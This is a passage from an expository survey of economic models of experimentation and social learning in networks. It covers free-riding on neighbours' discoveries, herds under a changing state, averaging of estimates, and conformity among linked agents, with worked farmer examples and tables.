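| Complete | 33% | 3.9 | 45% | 0.165 |
| Ring | 43% | 5.1 | 34% | 0.165 |
| Star | centre 0%, others 42% | 4.6 | 38% | centre 0.194, others 0.165 |

Agents in the ring experiment more and miss a good option less often, yet they earn the same as agents in the complete network. An agent who divides her effort must be indifferent between the two options. The immediate loss from a trial is the same in every network, so the benefit must be the same too. That benefit is the time she would otherwise spend not knowing that the option is good. When news travels slowly, everyone experiments more until this time is as short as it is in the complete network.

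The agent at the centre of the star learns every result first and leaves the experimenting to the others. The star therefore has the highest total payoff here, even if links are free. At high beliefs, agents in all three networks already experiment with full effort and can't do more to make up for slow information, so the complete network is best. At some beliefs where only the star's outer agents would experiment again after a failed first round, very patient agents do better in the star and very impatient ones do better in the complete network.

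Wuggenig compares only equilibria in which agents in the same position behave alike. The star network's advantage comes from unequal roles, so a complete network might do just as well if its agents also took on unequal roles.

### Why a neighbour's expected success reduces effort

In *Experimentation in Networks*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024) solve a model that covers many more networks. Each farmer can work on a new crop at a cost of c per unit of time. If the crop is good, her work succeeds at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and each success pays x. If it is bad, it never succeeds. She sees her neighbours' successes but not their efforts. After one success, her own or a neighbour's, she knows that the crop is good and works on it forever. Working forever on a good crop is worth y = (x − c)/r, where r is her discount rate.

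Suppose that she has seen no success, that her belief is p, and that if the crop is good her neighbours' successes will arrive at rate b. A success of her own would bring her x + y. But if she waited, she could expect to learn the same thing from a neighbour, which is worth y × b/(r + b) today. She therefore stops when

p × [x + y × r/(r + b)] = c.

With x = 4, c = 3 and r = 0.5, y is 2. A farmer with no neighbours stops at a belief of 0.50. A farmer who expects one neighbour to be working all the time stops at 0.64, and one who expects news almost immediately stops at 0.75, as a myopic farmer would.

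An agent experiments less when her neighbours' past lack of success lowers her belief that the state is good, and when she expects them to succeed later, which makes her own discovery less valuable. A neighbour's work discourages her more if it happens before she stops experimenting than after, because its failure can then also lower her belief while she is still deciding whether to continue.

Since nobody sees a farmer's effort, she can't influence the others by working less. If she is going to run a trial at all, she prefers to run it early, so she works at full effort until a certain time and then stops if she hasn't seen a success. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn can therefore describe each farmer's plan by her stopping time alone, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium of Keller and colleagues' model, farmers reduce their effort gradually.

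### Five farmers in a star

The table compares a farmer on her own with five farmers in a complete network and five in a star. All three cases use the same costs and payoffs and an initial belief of 0.55. The star figures are for an equilibrium in which the four outer farmers behave alike.

| | Alone | Complete network | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time each farmer experiments | 0.20 | 0.04 | centre 0, others 0.087 |
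| Total time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Chance of missing a good crop | 82% | 82% | 71% |
| Expected payoff | 0.028 | 0.164 | centre 0.316, others 0.171 |

In the complete network, as in Keller and colleagues' game, the five farmers together make only as many trials as one would alone.

In the star, an outer farmer hears of another's success only after the centre has seen it, started working and succeeded herself. When the outer farmers stop, each puts the probability that the crop is good at 0.526. If it is good, there is a 22% chance that one of the others has succeeded and that the centre is now working. News from the centre would take one unit of time on average, and discounting would reduce its value to two-thirds. An outer farmer's own success is therefore worth 4 + 2 × (1 − 0.22 × 2/3), or about 5.70. Multiplying this by 0.526 gives 3.0, which equals the cost of the work.

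The centre sees all four outer farmers directly. At the start, experimenting would bring her 2.98 per unit of time at a cost of 3, so she doesn't do it. She still helps the others, because news from one outer farmer reaches the rest through her later success. All five farmers do better with the star's four links than with the complete network's ten.

### How many links are too many

For large populations, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn examine separately whether everyone eventually learns the truth and how well off the farmers are. Eventual learning alone doesn't determine welfare, because farmers who discount the future also care when the news arrives.

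On an infinite line with an initial belief of 0.70, each farmer works for 0.18 units of time, compared with 0.85 if she were alone. In the diffusion phase that follows, a farmer who has seen a neighbour succeed keeps working, and her own success informs the next farmer along. If the crop is good, someone on the line has succeeded, so everyone eventually learns that it is good. But a farmer who has stopped without news waits another three units of time on average for this news.

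The line is the simplest infinite tree, a network without closed loops. If each farmer has n neighbours, let a be the probability that a given neighbour is working, for a farmer who has stopped, has seen no success and supposes that the crop is good. During the diffusion phase,

da/dt = (n − 2)a(1 − a).

As time passes, the neighbour is more likely to have heard of a success, but her own continued lack of success suggests that she hasn't. On the line these effects cancel out, so a stays constant. With three or more neighbours the first effect is stronger, and diffusion speeds up.

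Large random networks in which everyone has the same number of links look like trees locally. Each informed farmer reaches about n others per unit of time, so the number who know grows roughly like e^(nt), and a discovery reaches a population of N in about ln(N)/n units of time. For full learning, farmers must still find it worthwhile to experiment even if they expect certain news after that delay. The shortest such delay, σ, solves

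p₀ × [x + (1 − e^(−rσ))y] = c,

where p₀ is the initial belief. For p₀ = 0.70, σ is 0.31. As a rough guide, a million farmers could then have up to 13.8/0.31, or about 45, links each before full learning failed. At an initial belief of 0.55, the limit would be only about five.

| Links per farmer in a very large random network (p₀ = 0.70) | Chance of missing a good crop | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
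| Two | 0% | 0.80 |
| A larger fixed number | 0% | between 0.80 and 1.20 |
| Growing with the population, up to the limit | 0% | 1.20 |
| Above the limit, but a negligible share of the population | up to 14% | 1.20 |
| A fixed share of the population | 14% to 43% | falling from 1.20 to 0.80 |
| Everyone | 43% | 0.80 |

Adding links never increases total information, but the payoff rises, levels off and then falls. The peak of 1.20 is the highest payoff that any network can give its worst-off member in equilibrium at this belief. While the payoff is level, extra links at first change neither the number of discoveries nor when they arrive, and above the limit they bring fewer discoveries, but sooner. Once each farmer is linked to a fixed share of the population, she hears much of the bad news while she is still deciding whether to continue, which reduces experimentation further and lowers her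 payoff.

In a core-periphery network, several central farmers are linked to everyone, while the outer farmers are linked only to the centre. At a belief of 0.70, the critical number of central farmers is three. With one or two, news reaches the outer farmers slowly enough that they keep experimenting and everyone eventually learns the truth, but the outer farmers earn less than 1.20. With four or more, as long as they are a negligible share of the population, the outer farmers earn 1.20 but may all miss a good crop. In a random network, farmers can both learn fully and earn the highest payoff, because the timing of news adjusts to how much they experiment.

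The number of neighbours seems to matter more than the kind of link. An earlier draft, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), finds that farmers in a tree network prefer one-way links to mutual ones, but would rather gain one more neighbour than switch from mutual to one-way links.

### When local groups join up

Manso and Pourbabaee (2026), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, reduce the problem to two periods, which gives an explicit formula for when everyone experiments. In each period, an agent chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one. If the risky action is good, it pays 1 with probability q and loses a otherwise. If it is bad, it always loses a. Between the periods she sees the results of her contacts' first-period trials. The two periods' payoffs have weights 1 − δ and δ. Everyone experiments in the first period if their shared belief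 is above

a(1 − δ) / {q[(1 + a)(1 − δ) + δ(q − a(1 − q))S]}.

Only S depends on the network. It is the probability that, if the risky action is good and everyone tries it, none of an agent's contacts succeeds. The agent's own trial is useful for the second period only in that case. More contacts reduce S and so raise the threshold. For a given average number of contacts, S is higher if the number varies more, because an agent may then have very few.

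Suppose links form at random, with the same probability for every pair of agents in a very large population. The next table gives the thresholds for a = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

| Average links per agent | Threshold if agents see neighbours' results | Planner's threshold in the same case | Threshold if results reach everyone connected by a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
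| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Once agents are linked, free-riding keeps their threshold above the planner's. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy for a related problem. A mechanism controls who receives information, and access to that information is the only reward for exploring.

If results travel along whole paths, almost everyone belongs to a small connected group until the average number of links per agent passes one. Above that average, a single connected group, called the giant component, contains a fixed share of the population. If successes are rare, a small group will probably produce none, while a giant component in which everyone experiments will almost certainly produce at least one. With q = 0.002, S is 0.99 at an average of 0.8 links, 0.68 at 1.2 and 0.20 at 2.

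The effect on behaviour can still be tiny. In the example that Manso and Pourbabaee plot for this value of q, the threshold rises only from about 0.49945 to 0.49950 over the whole range of connectivity. The agents give the second period a weight of only 0.1, and a trial has at most a 1 in 500 chance of success, so a trial is worth little to them even when they are alone.

### Where the models disagree

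In Manso and Pourbabaee's model, when some agents experiment and others don't, an extra link leaves the average payoff unchanged, because experimentation falls just enough to keep each agent's chance of hearing about a success the same. The same indifference equalised payoffs in Wuggenig's ring and complete network. In small groups whose members do not randomise, the average payoff can drop when an extra link leads one agent to stop experimenting. These drops disappear as the population grows, so Manso and Pourbabaee do not find that payoffs eventually fall in large populations.

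The timing of news probably explains why this result differs from Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's. In the two-period model, all news arrives after everyone has decided whether to experiment, so others' failures can't discourage anyone partway through. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, payoffs fall only once networks are dense enough that much of the news arrives while farmers are still experimenting.

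The models also give different results for the royal family network. In Bala and Goyal's example, a few poor harvests among the royals can stop everyone from experimenting. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, some ordinary farmers succeed before they stop, and because one success is proof, it outweighs any amount of bad news. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show that even forward-looking agents on a royal family network can fail to learn the truth in some equilibria if each agent's initial private evidence has limited strength.

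All these conclusions about experimentation assume that links reveal results. When agents see only one another's choices, more links may add very little. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) proves that, in that case, the slowest learner's speed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of agents, their network or their strategies. Its agents receive private evidence over time without having to experiment. In the two-player game of Renault and colleagues, hiding results could even lead to too much experimentation.

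### If the state can change

Links between farmers should still reduce the incentive to experiment when the state changes over time. A farmer who expects to hear from her neighbours soon gains less from her own trial, whether the knowledge lasts for a season or forever. So the best-connected farmers should still tend to experiment least, and slower links should still encourage others to experiment more. But this reasoning applies when farmers learn from successes. When Khromenkova's pairs of farmers learned from disasters in a changing environment, they could encourage each other to experiment.

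The results on full learning depend on the state being fixed. On the infinite line, farmers learn the truth because a discovery remains true however long it takes to reach them. If the state changes, news loses value as it travels. Sparse networks therefore lose part of their advantage, and the critical numbers of links would depend on how fast the state changes as well as on how impatient the farmers are. An intermediate number of links may well remain best, but this does not follow from any of these models.

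Permanent lock-in also requires a fixed state. Khromenkova's farmers sometimes return to an abandoned crop without news, although a myopic farmer with two equally promising seeds would still need news from someone who planted the other one before switching. For Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's farmers, one success permanently settles whether a crop is good, but it can't do so when the state switches over time.

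## Learning from neighbours about a moving state

Information about a switching state goes out of date, so a group has to keep collecting it. In most of the models so far, agents learned from harvests, so somebody had to plant the seed that looked worse. In another family of models, an agent learns from private signals, such as a weather forecast or a soil test, which she can get whatever she plants. She also sees what others chose, but not how well it turned out. Nobody in these models has to take the worse-looking action, but somebody still has to act on her own signal instead of copying, or the group's choices stop reflecting the state.

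### Herds that wear off

Suppose farmers choose between two seeds one after another, each choosing only once. Each farmer sees all the earlier choices and gets a free forecast of which seed is better, which is right with probability α. If the earlier choices favour one seed strongly enough, a farmer does best to plant it even when her own forecast favours the other. The next farmer then learns nothing new from her choice and copies too. Economists call this an informational cascade. If the better seed never changes, the cascade never ends, even if two unlucky forecasts started it on the wrong seed.

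Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, let the state flip with probability f after each choice. If α = 0.7, f = 0.01 and the first two farmers plant the heat-tolerant seed, the third can infer that both had forecasts of warmth. Before seeing her own forecast, she therefore puts the probability of a warm climate at 0.84. A cool forecast would lower this only to 0.69, so she plants the heat-tolerant seed whatever her forecast, and so do the farmers after her. While they copy, no new information arrives, and the chance of a flip moves their shared belief 2% of the way towards 1/2 with every choice. After 26 copiers the belief has dropped below 0.7, and the next farmer follows her own forecast.

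A herd on one action can start only if f is below α(1 − α), which is 0.21 here. Above that value, the belief loses so much between choices that it never becomes strong enough to outweigh a forecast. Since α(1 − α) cannot exceed 1/4, no herd of any kind forms when f is between 1/4 and 3/4. (When the state flips almost every time, agents can herd on alternating between the two actions.) The length of a herd cannot exceed

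log[1 − 2α(1 − α)] / log(1 − 2f).

With f = 0.001, the longest herd has 272 copiers instead of 26. With f = 0.01 and better forecasts (α = 0.9), the longest herd has only nine copiers, because overriding a better forecast takes a stronger belief.

Faster change gave a forward-looking agent less time to use what she learned. But these farmers choose only once, so for them faster change only makes old knowledge outdated sooner. Huang (2024) uses a similar model to explain fads, in which the popular action keeps changing.

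### Averaging neighbours' estimates

A farmer's sowing date can take many values, so it conveys more about what she believes than her choice between two seeds. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2017), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, study agents who estimate a number that moves by a random step each period. Each agent takes a new measurement, sees her neighbours' estimates from the previous period, and forms her new estimate as a weighted average of the measurement and those estimates.

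Consider a complete network with very many agents. Let the steps have variance 1 and the measurement errors variance v. If everyone gives weight w to her own measurement and 1 − w to the previous average estimate, the variance of each agent's error settles at

w²v + (1 − w)² / [1 − (1 − w)²].

The first term comes from the agent's own measurement. The second comes from the average, in which individual errors cancel out but which lags behind the state. An agent choosing w for herself takes this lag as given, but if all agents relied more on their own measurements, the average would contain fresher information and lag less. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agents who each choose their own best weights can therefore all end up with larger errors than under a well-chosen common rule. The next table, calculated from their model, shows that the difference is small when measurements are good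 and large when they are poor.

| Variance of an agent's error | v = 1 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on her own | 0.618 | 9.51 |
| Very many agents, each choosing her own best weight | 0.555 | 6.94 |
| Very many agents, best common weight | 0.550 | 4.79 |
| Agent who knows the previous state exactly | 0.500 | 0.99 |

Agents could do much better by remembering a single number, their best estimate of the previous state. An agent in a complete network knows how much weight everyone gave to that old estimate, so she can subtract its contribution from the average she now sees. This leaves the average of everyone's latest measurements. Frongillo and colleagues prove that this method gives the smallest error of any linear rule, and in a very large population it achieves the result in the last row of the table.

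### Subtracting a stale source

An agent without such a memory can make the same subtraction if her neighbours' signals differ in quality. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2022) shows this for agents in a general network, where each agent chooses the best weights given everyone else's.

Suppose that a farmer's two neighbours are cooperatives, A and B, each of which publishes the average of its many members' estimates of the best sowing date. Members of both know what the best date was a year earlier, day 100, and have their own signals about the present one, day 110. A's members have good signals, whose errors have a quarter of the variance of the date's yearly movement, so they give them a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. B's members have poor signals, with four times that variance, and give them a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Individual errors cancel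 out in the averages, so the cooperatives publish

A: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 = 108, and B: 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 100 = 102.

The farmer knows neither date. If she took the average of the two reports, she would get 105, which is halfway back to the outdated date. But she knows the weights, so she can choose a combination in which the old date cancels out:

(4/3) × 108 − (1/3) × 102 = 110.

She gives B a negative weight because its report is mostly old news, which she wants to remove from A's report. If both cooperatives had equally good signals and used a weight of 0.5, both would publish 105. That would fit a move from 100 to 110 as well as one from 104 to 106, so she could not tell which had happened.

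The method needs many neighbours. If A and B were single farmers, their signal errors would not cancel, and subtracting B's report would magnify them. The best weights would then be about 0.94 for A and 0.06 for B, both positive.

Dasaratha and colleagues prove that large random networks have an equilibrium in which agents' errors about the previous state shrink about as fast as possible, provided everyone has many neighbours at each of at least two levels of signal quality. When everyone in a complete network has equally good signals, those errors stay above a fixed level however many neighbours the agents have. Differences in network position are a poor substitute for differences in signal quality. In calculations on the social networks of Indian villages, varied signal quality improved learning much more than a favourable network did.

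Worse information can therefore help everyone. In the v = 100 column of the table, the agents' errors have a variance of 6.94. If half of a large enough population had even poorer measurements, all the agents could work out the previous state almost exactly, and the variance would fall below 1. This works only if agents understand how their neighbours reason. Naive agents treat their neighbours' estimates as independent and give every estimate a positive weight, so they never remove the outdated information.

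### Paying for a signal when copying is free

All these signals are free. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2024) instead let agents decide whether to buy a signal. This is the closest these models come to a choice between exploration and exploitation. The price is fixed, whereas a farmer who tries the other seed expects to lose more the surer she is that her own is better.

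Each season, a very large number of new farmers each see n seed choices picked at random from the previous season. Each farmer may then pay c for a forecast that identifies the right seed with probability π. The right seed earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Which seed is right depends on the state, which flips with probability f between seasons. If π = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a farmer who buys the forecast and follows it earns 0.8 on average, so she buys it only if copying would be right less than 80% of the time.

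Suppose first that n = 1. Copying cannot be right more than 80% of the time, because nobody would then buy a forecast, and the farmers' choices would soon have nothing to do with the climate. If f is below 0.125, copying is right exactly 80% of the time, and a share β of farmers buy. Buyers are right 90% of the time and copiers 80%, so a share 0.8 + 0.1β of last season's choices were right when the farmers made them. Allowing for a flip since then,

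(1 − f)(0.8 + 0.1β) + f(0.2 − 0.1β) = 0.8, which gives β = 6f/(1 − 2f).

| Average seasons between changes | Share who buy a forecast | Share with the right seed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 87.5% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 80.6% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 80.1% | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 80.0% | 0.80 |

As changes become rarer, farmers almost stop buying forecasts, but they get no better at choosing seeds. They earn exactly what they would if they could not see one another and always bought forecasts. For the same reason, the copiers and learners in Rogers' model ended up no better off than if nobody could copy.

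### Why a second observation does not help

If the state were fixed, seeing two choices instead of one would solve the problem. Suppose 90% of farmers have the right seed. Next season, those who see two matching choices copy them, and those who see one of each buy a forecast that is right 90% of the time. The share who are right rises to 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9, or 97%, then to 99%, and eventually approaches 100%. Lévy and colleagues prove in the *Supplement to "Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment"* (2024) that learning is complete in this sense for any sample of two or more, even though signals cost money.

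This result fails at any positive flip rate. Suppose farmers who see two matching choices never buy a forecast, and nearly everyone plants the local seed, while a small share x plants the heat-tolerant one. About 2x of the next season's farmers see one of each and buy a forecast. In a warm spell, nine-tenths of these buyers choose the heat-tolerant seed, so the minority grows by a factor of 1.8 each season. In a cool spell, only a tenth do, so the minority shrinks to a fifth of its size each season. One season of each leaves it at 36% of its original size. Since warm and cool spells are equally long on average, the minority eventually disappears, and the population plants only one seed from then on.

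Farmers' choices would then be useless as a guide to the climate, and every farmer would want to buy a forecast, which contradicts the assumption that most do not. So in equilibrium, some farmers must buy even after seeing two matching choices. They will do this only if two matching choices are right at most 80% of the time, so the average payoff is again 0.8. If some signals are stronger than others, farmers who see two choices do worse than those who see one, at least when the climate rarely changes.

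### A consensus that outlives its reason

Lévy and colleagues also prove that when changes are rare and farmers see at least two choices, nearly all farmers plant the same seed at any given time. A farmer who copied the first choice she saw would earn at most f less than the average farmer. Seeing the second choice therefore raises her payoff by at most f. Whenever the two choices differ, her belief is 1/2, and buying a forecast raises her expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. The two choices therefore differ with probability at most f/0.3, or one time in 300 if f = 0.001.

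After a change, the old consensus persists for a long time because hardly anyone sees a dissenting choice that would prompt her to buy. Once dissent becomes noticeable, the population switches within a few seasons. In the example, the population spends a fifth of its time in an outdated consensus. By a rough calculation, if the state changes every 1,000 seasons, the population must take about 300 seasons to abandon an outdated consensus. The dissenting minority grows by a factor of 1.8 per season, so it must start from a share below 10⁻⁶⁰. Only an infinite population can contain so small a minority, so the result has the same weakness as the one for large populations that learn by playing.

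A planner could do much better with very few extra purchases. Suppose she requires each farmer who sees two matching choices to buy a forecast with probability 0.001, the same as the flip rate. The majority then switches 11 seasons after a change, and the average payoff is about 0.99. As changes become rarer, the payoff approaches 1. But farmers will not follow this plan voluntarily, because the consensus would be right about 99% of the time and nobody would pay for a forecast that is right only 90% of the time.

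Larger samples do not necessarily help either. If signals are accurate and cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the payoff stays at π − c. For samples of three, signals that are right more than about 87% of the time are accurate enough. With less accurate signals the payoff can be higher, though in numerical results for samples of three, learning always remains incomplete. Over part of this range, making signals more accurate lowers the payoff, because better-informed buyers make more similar choices and fewer dissenters are left to start the next switch. In an earlier draft, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) find that seeing older choices can help because they are less alike.

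When signals are accurate but expensive, following the minority can even be best. A population moves quickly towards a correct consensus but slowly away from an outdated one, so a farmer who sees two local seeds and one heat-tolerant seed is probably observing a population that is abandoning the local seed. In the numerical results, farmers in this position who do not buy a signal plant the heat-tolerant seed, which helps the population adapt.

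The exception is when signals are free and occasionally strong enough to overturn any belief. Agents then never have a reason to ignore their own information, and their payoff approaches 1 as changes in the state become rare.

### Tuning an algorithm's memory

Engineers who design networks of sensors or robots can choose how the agents update their beliefs. Under one standard rule, each agent updates its belief with new data and then averages it with its neighbours' beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) shows that this rule can respond slowly when the true state changes. In the paper's simulation, ten agents judge whether the weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the state changes from sunny to rainy at step 200. By then the agents are so sure it is sunny that the one shown in the paper keeps that belief until about step 350. It then switches to cloudy, and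 recognises rain only at about step 550.

Their remedy is a parameter δ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent multiplies the logarithm of her old odds by 1 − δ and the logarithm of the new evidence's likelihood ratio by δ, adds the two, and averages the result with her neighbours' results. With δ = 0.1, evidence from 20 steps ago has about 12% of the weight of new evidence, and with δ = 0.01 it has 82%. While the state stays the same, the probability of error falls exponentially as 1/δ rises, so halving δ roughly squares that probability, for example from 1% to 0.01%. But the agents then take about twice as long to forget an outdated belief.

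The rule doesn't use any knowledge of how the state changes. *Distributed Bayesian Learning of Dynamic States* (Kayaalp, Bordignon and colleagues, 2022) assumes that agents know the switching probabilities of a Markov state. Each agent first adjusts her belief for a possible switch, as the farmer did when her news grew old, then adds her new observation, and finally averages her belief with her neighbours' on a logarithmic scale. Her belief stays within a bounded distance of the one a central computer would calculate from all the data, even if the state changes quickly. In simulations, this method tracked the state better than adaptive social learning.

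It also has a parameter, γ, that sets the weight of new evidence. Averaging over K agents reduces each observation to 1/K of its proper weight. In a complete network with equal weights, setting γ = K corrects this exactly, so every agent holds the same belief as the central computer.

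## Why closely linked agents fail to notice a change

Because they get no forecasts or sensor readings, the agents in the network model of Acemoglu and colleagues discover a change only if one of them takes the action that looks worse. They are myopic, so none of them does this on purpose.

### Two actions and two kinds of link

At every moment, each of n agents takes action 0 or 1. One action yields one unit more than the other for every agent, and at rate λ a fair coin toss redraws which action is better. All agents start with action 0.

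Agents joined by a strong link see each other's actions and payoffs immediately, while those joined by a weak link see them only occasionally. At random moments, which arrive at rate γ, one weak link between two agents taking different actions becomes active and shows each agent the other's current action and payoff. The link is then unavailable until another random signal, which arrives at rate φ, makes it available again. Weak links between agents taking the same action never become active. This simplifies the proofs and loses nothing, since neither agent could learn anything about the ranking from the other.

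An agent also receives a conformity payoff of τ for each strong neighbour who takes the same action as she does. For example, a farmer might gain from sharing equipment or a buyer with her neighbours.

Finally, agents sometimes tremble, which means they take the action they did not intend. Trembles occur at rate ε across the whole network, and each one affects a single agent picked at random, so adding agents does not make trembles more frequent. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that ε is much smaller than λ and γ.

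They measure welfare as the long-run average share of agents who take the better action. This leaves out the conformity payoffs.

### What counts as news

Agents can learn of a change only from a comparison between the two actions, whether it comes from a tremble, a weak link or a strong neighbour. The main result depends on the assumption that an agent learns nothing about a change from its own payoff alone.

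Suppose a farmer harvested 6 tonnes from the local seed last year, when the heat-tolerant seed would have given her 5. This year she harvests 5 tonnes from the same seed. The heat-tolerant seed would now have given her either 4 or 6, and she can't tell which from her own field. Her harvest carries no information about which seed is better only if good and bad years occur independently of the seeds' ranking.

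Without news, her belief in the familiar seed decays towards 1/2, but in a network, silence slows the decay. If the familiar seed is still better, a distant farmer who trembles sees her mistake and goes back, and our farmer hears nothing. If the other seed has become better, the distant farmer keeps it, her neighbours copy her, and the news spreads. Hearing nothing is therefore weak evidence for the familiar seed. If nearly all trembles happen out of her sight, her belief b follows the same kind of equation as that of Khromenkova's farmers, who learned from disasters:

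db/dt = λ(1/2 − b) + εb(1 − b).

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent's belief settles at about 0.5025 instead of 0.5. Because it stays above 1/2, every change of action in the network must start with a tremble or a weak link.

### One action for everyone within reach

If τ is at most 1/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of strong neighbours that any agent has, all agents joined by a path of strong links take the same action. Suppose that Ada and Ben are strong neighbours and that only Ben is taking the better action. Each sees both payoffs, so both know which action is better. By switching, Ada gains one unit and also starts to match Ben. She loses less than one unit by no longer matching her other neighbours, because there are at most d_max − 1 of them. She therefore switches, and her remaining neighbours then face the same choice.

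The limit on τ matters most for the agent who trembles first, because nobody has joined her yet. If she has four strong neighbours, she loses 4τ in conformity payoffs by keeping the better action, so she is willing to keep it only if τ is at most 1/4.

News travels along strong links without delay, so a line of 1,000 farmers behaves just like a complete network. But a farmer on the line that Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn studied had to wait until her neighbour herself succeeded.

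### Barely better than a coin toss

To calculate welfare, Acemoglu and colleagues record who is taking which action, which action is better and which weak links are available just before each redraw. These records form a Markov chain, and they prove that it settles into a long-run distribution. Welfare is the share of agents taking the better action, averaged over that distribution.

The calculation is short if there are no weak links and strong links join everyone, directly or through others. Just before a redraw, the agents are then either all right or all wrong. With probability 1/2, the redraw makes their common action the better one, and they keep it until the next redraw, since anyone who trembles goes straight back. With probability 1/2, it makes their action the worse one, and they correct this only if somebody trembles before the next redraw. Trembles arrive at rate ε and redraws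 at rate λ, so a tremble comes first with probability q = ε/(λ + ε). Whether the agents were right or wrong before, they are all right at the next redraw with probability

1/2 + q/2 = 1/2 + ε/[2(λ + ε)].

This is also their welfare. For λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, q is 1/101 and welfare is about 0.505. Out of 1,000 redraws, about 500 leave the agents with the right action by luck, and trembles correct the action before the next redraw in about five of the other 500.

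If the network consists of several components with no links between them, each component gets only some of the trembles and does worse. The formula is therefore an upper limit for every network without weak links, as long as τ is at most 1/d_max. With the same λ and ε, 100 farmers with no links would each have the right seed only 50.005% of the time. Strong links help because everyone benefits from each tremble, but they also remove all disagreement, so the next change again goes unnoticed until someone trembles. The imitators in a large population had a similar problem.

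The result depends on how rare trembles are across the whole network. If each agent instead trembled independently at a rate of 0.01, the network's tremble rate would grow with its size, as the table shows for λ = 1.

| Number of agents | Trembles per redraw in the whole network | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.955 |

A village of 1,000 careless farmers would follow the climate well without any weak links. The low figure of 0.505 applies to small groups, or to large ones whose members almost never make mistakes. The model also understates the harm a tremble can do. An agent who trembles can switch back immediately and loses almost nothing, whereas a farmer who planted the wrong seed would lose a season's harvest.

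### Knowing better and conforming anyway

Strong conformity payoffs can keep agents on the wrong action even when they know it is wrong. Suppose five farmers all have strong links to one another, with τ = 0.3, and all plant the local seed until one plants the heat-tolerant seed by mistake. Everyone sees that it now yields one unit more. If she kept planting it, she would gain that unit but lose 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 units by differing from her neighbours, so she returns to the local seed. The others make the same calculation and don't switch.

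Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this happens throughout the network whenever τ exceeds 1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest number of strong neighbours any agent has. Every agent then keeps action 0 forever, and welfare is exactly 1/2.

The five farmers would each gain one unit if they all switched together. That would also be an equilibrium, because a farmer whose four neighbours had switched would gain 2.2 units by following them. The proof assumes that each agent's neighbours keep their current choices, which rules out a joint move. Farmers who could meet and agree to switch together might therefore escape the old equilibrium.

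When τ is between 1/d_max and 1/d_min, strongly linked agents can continue to take different actions. For example, let τ = 0.4, and let the last farmer in a line have a strong link to one member of a close group of five. A farmer in the line has at most two neighbours, so if she discovers that the new seed is better, she loses at most 0.8 units of conformity payoff by keeping it. The new seed then spreads along the line. The group member linked to the line sees the better harvests too, but switching would gain her 1 + 0.4 units and lose her 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the group keeps the old seed. When the old seed becomes better again, the farmers in the line see this from the group's harvests and return to it, so the whole network uses one seed again.

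Experimental evidence indicates that conformity can hold back change in this way. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) let the preferences of small experimental societies drift, so that members had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the cost of not conforming. In 96% of the societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When the subjects set the cost of non-conformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The subjects who started a change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more.

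In that experiment the subjects' preferences changed, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model a hidden state changes. The results therefore support the model's treatment of conformity but do not test how agents learn. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* adds that people can also misjudge what others want, which can make a norm persist after most people have stopped preferring it.

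### Replacing a strong link with a weak one

Acemoglu and colleagues show that weakening the link between two agents lowers welfare, even if strong links remove disagreement too quickly. They compare a pair with a strong link to a pair with a weak link that is available again immediately after each use.

Just before a redraw, the weakly linked agents are both right, both wrong or split. Let m be the share of redraws at which they are split. From a split, they cannot both be wrong at the next redraw, because one of them always has the better action and keeps it until then. If they agree, they are in the same position as a strongly linked pair, and both are wrong at the next redraw with probability (1 − q)/2. Over the long run, they are therefore both wrong at a share (1 − m)(1 − q)/2 of redraws and both right at a share (1 − m)(1 + q)/2. Exactly one agent is right when they are split, so their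 welfare is

(1 − m)(1 + q)/2 + m/2 = 1/2 + (1 − m)q/2.

For a strongly linked pair m is zero. The weakly linked pair's advantage over a coin toss is smaller by exactly the share of the time that they disagree. Solving the chain gives m/(1 − m) = qλ/(2γ + ε), which leads to these figures for λ = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Link between the two agents | Share of time they disagree | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
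| Strong | 0% | 0.5050 |
| Weak, γ = 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.5047 |
| Weak, γ = 0.01 | 25% | 0.5037 |
| None | 50% | 0.5025 |

The differences are tiny because trembles are so rare that neither pair does much better than chance. Disagreement hurts a pair's performance because one of its two members is then wrong. In a larger network, a few dissenters could inform many others, which is why a mixture of strong and weak links can do much better.

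### When an agent's own payoff reveals the change

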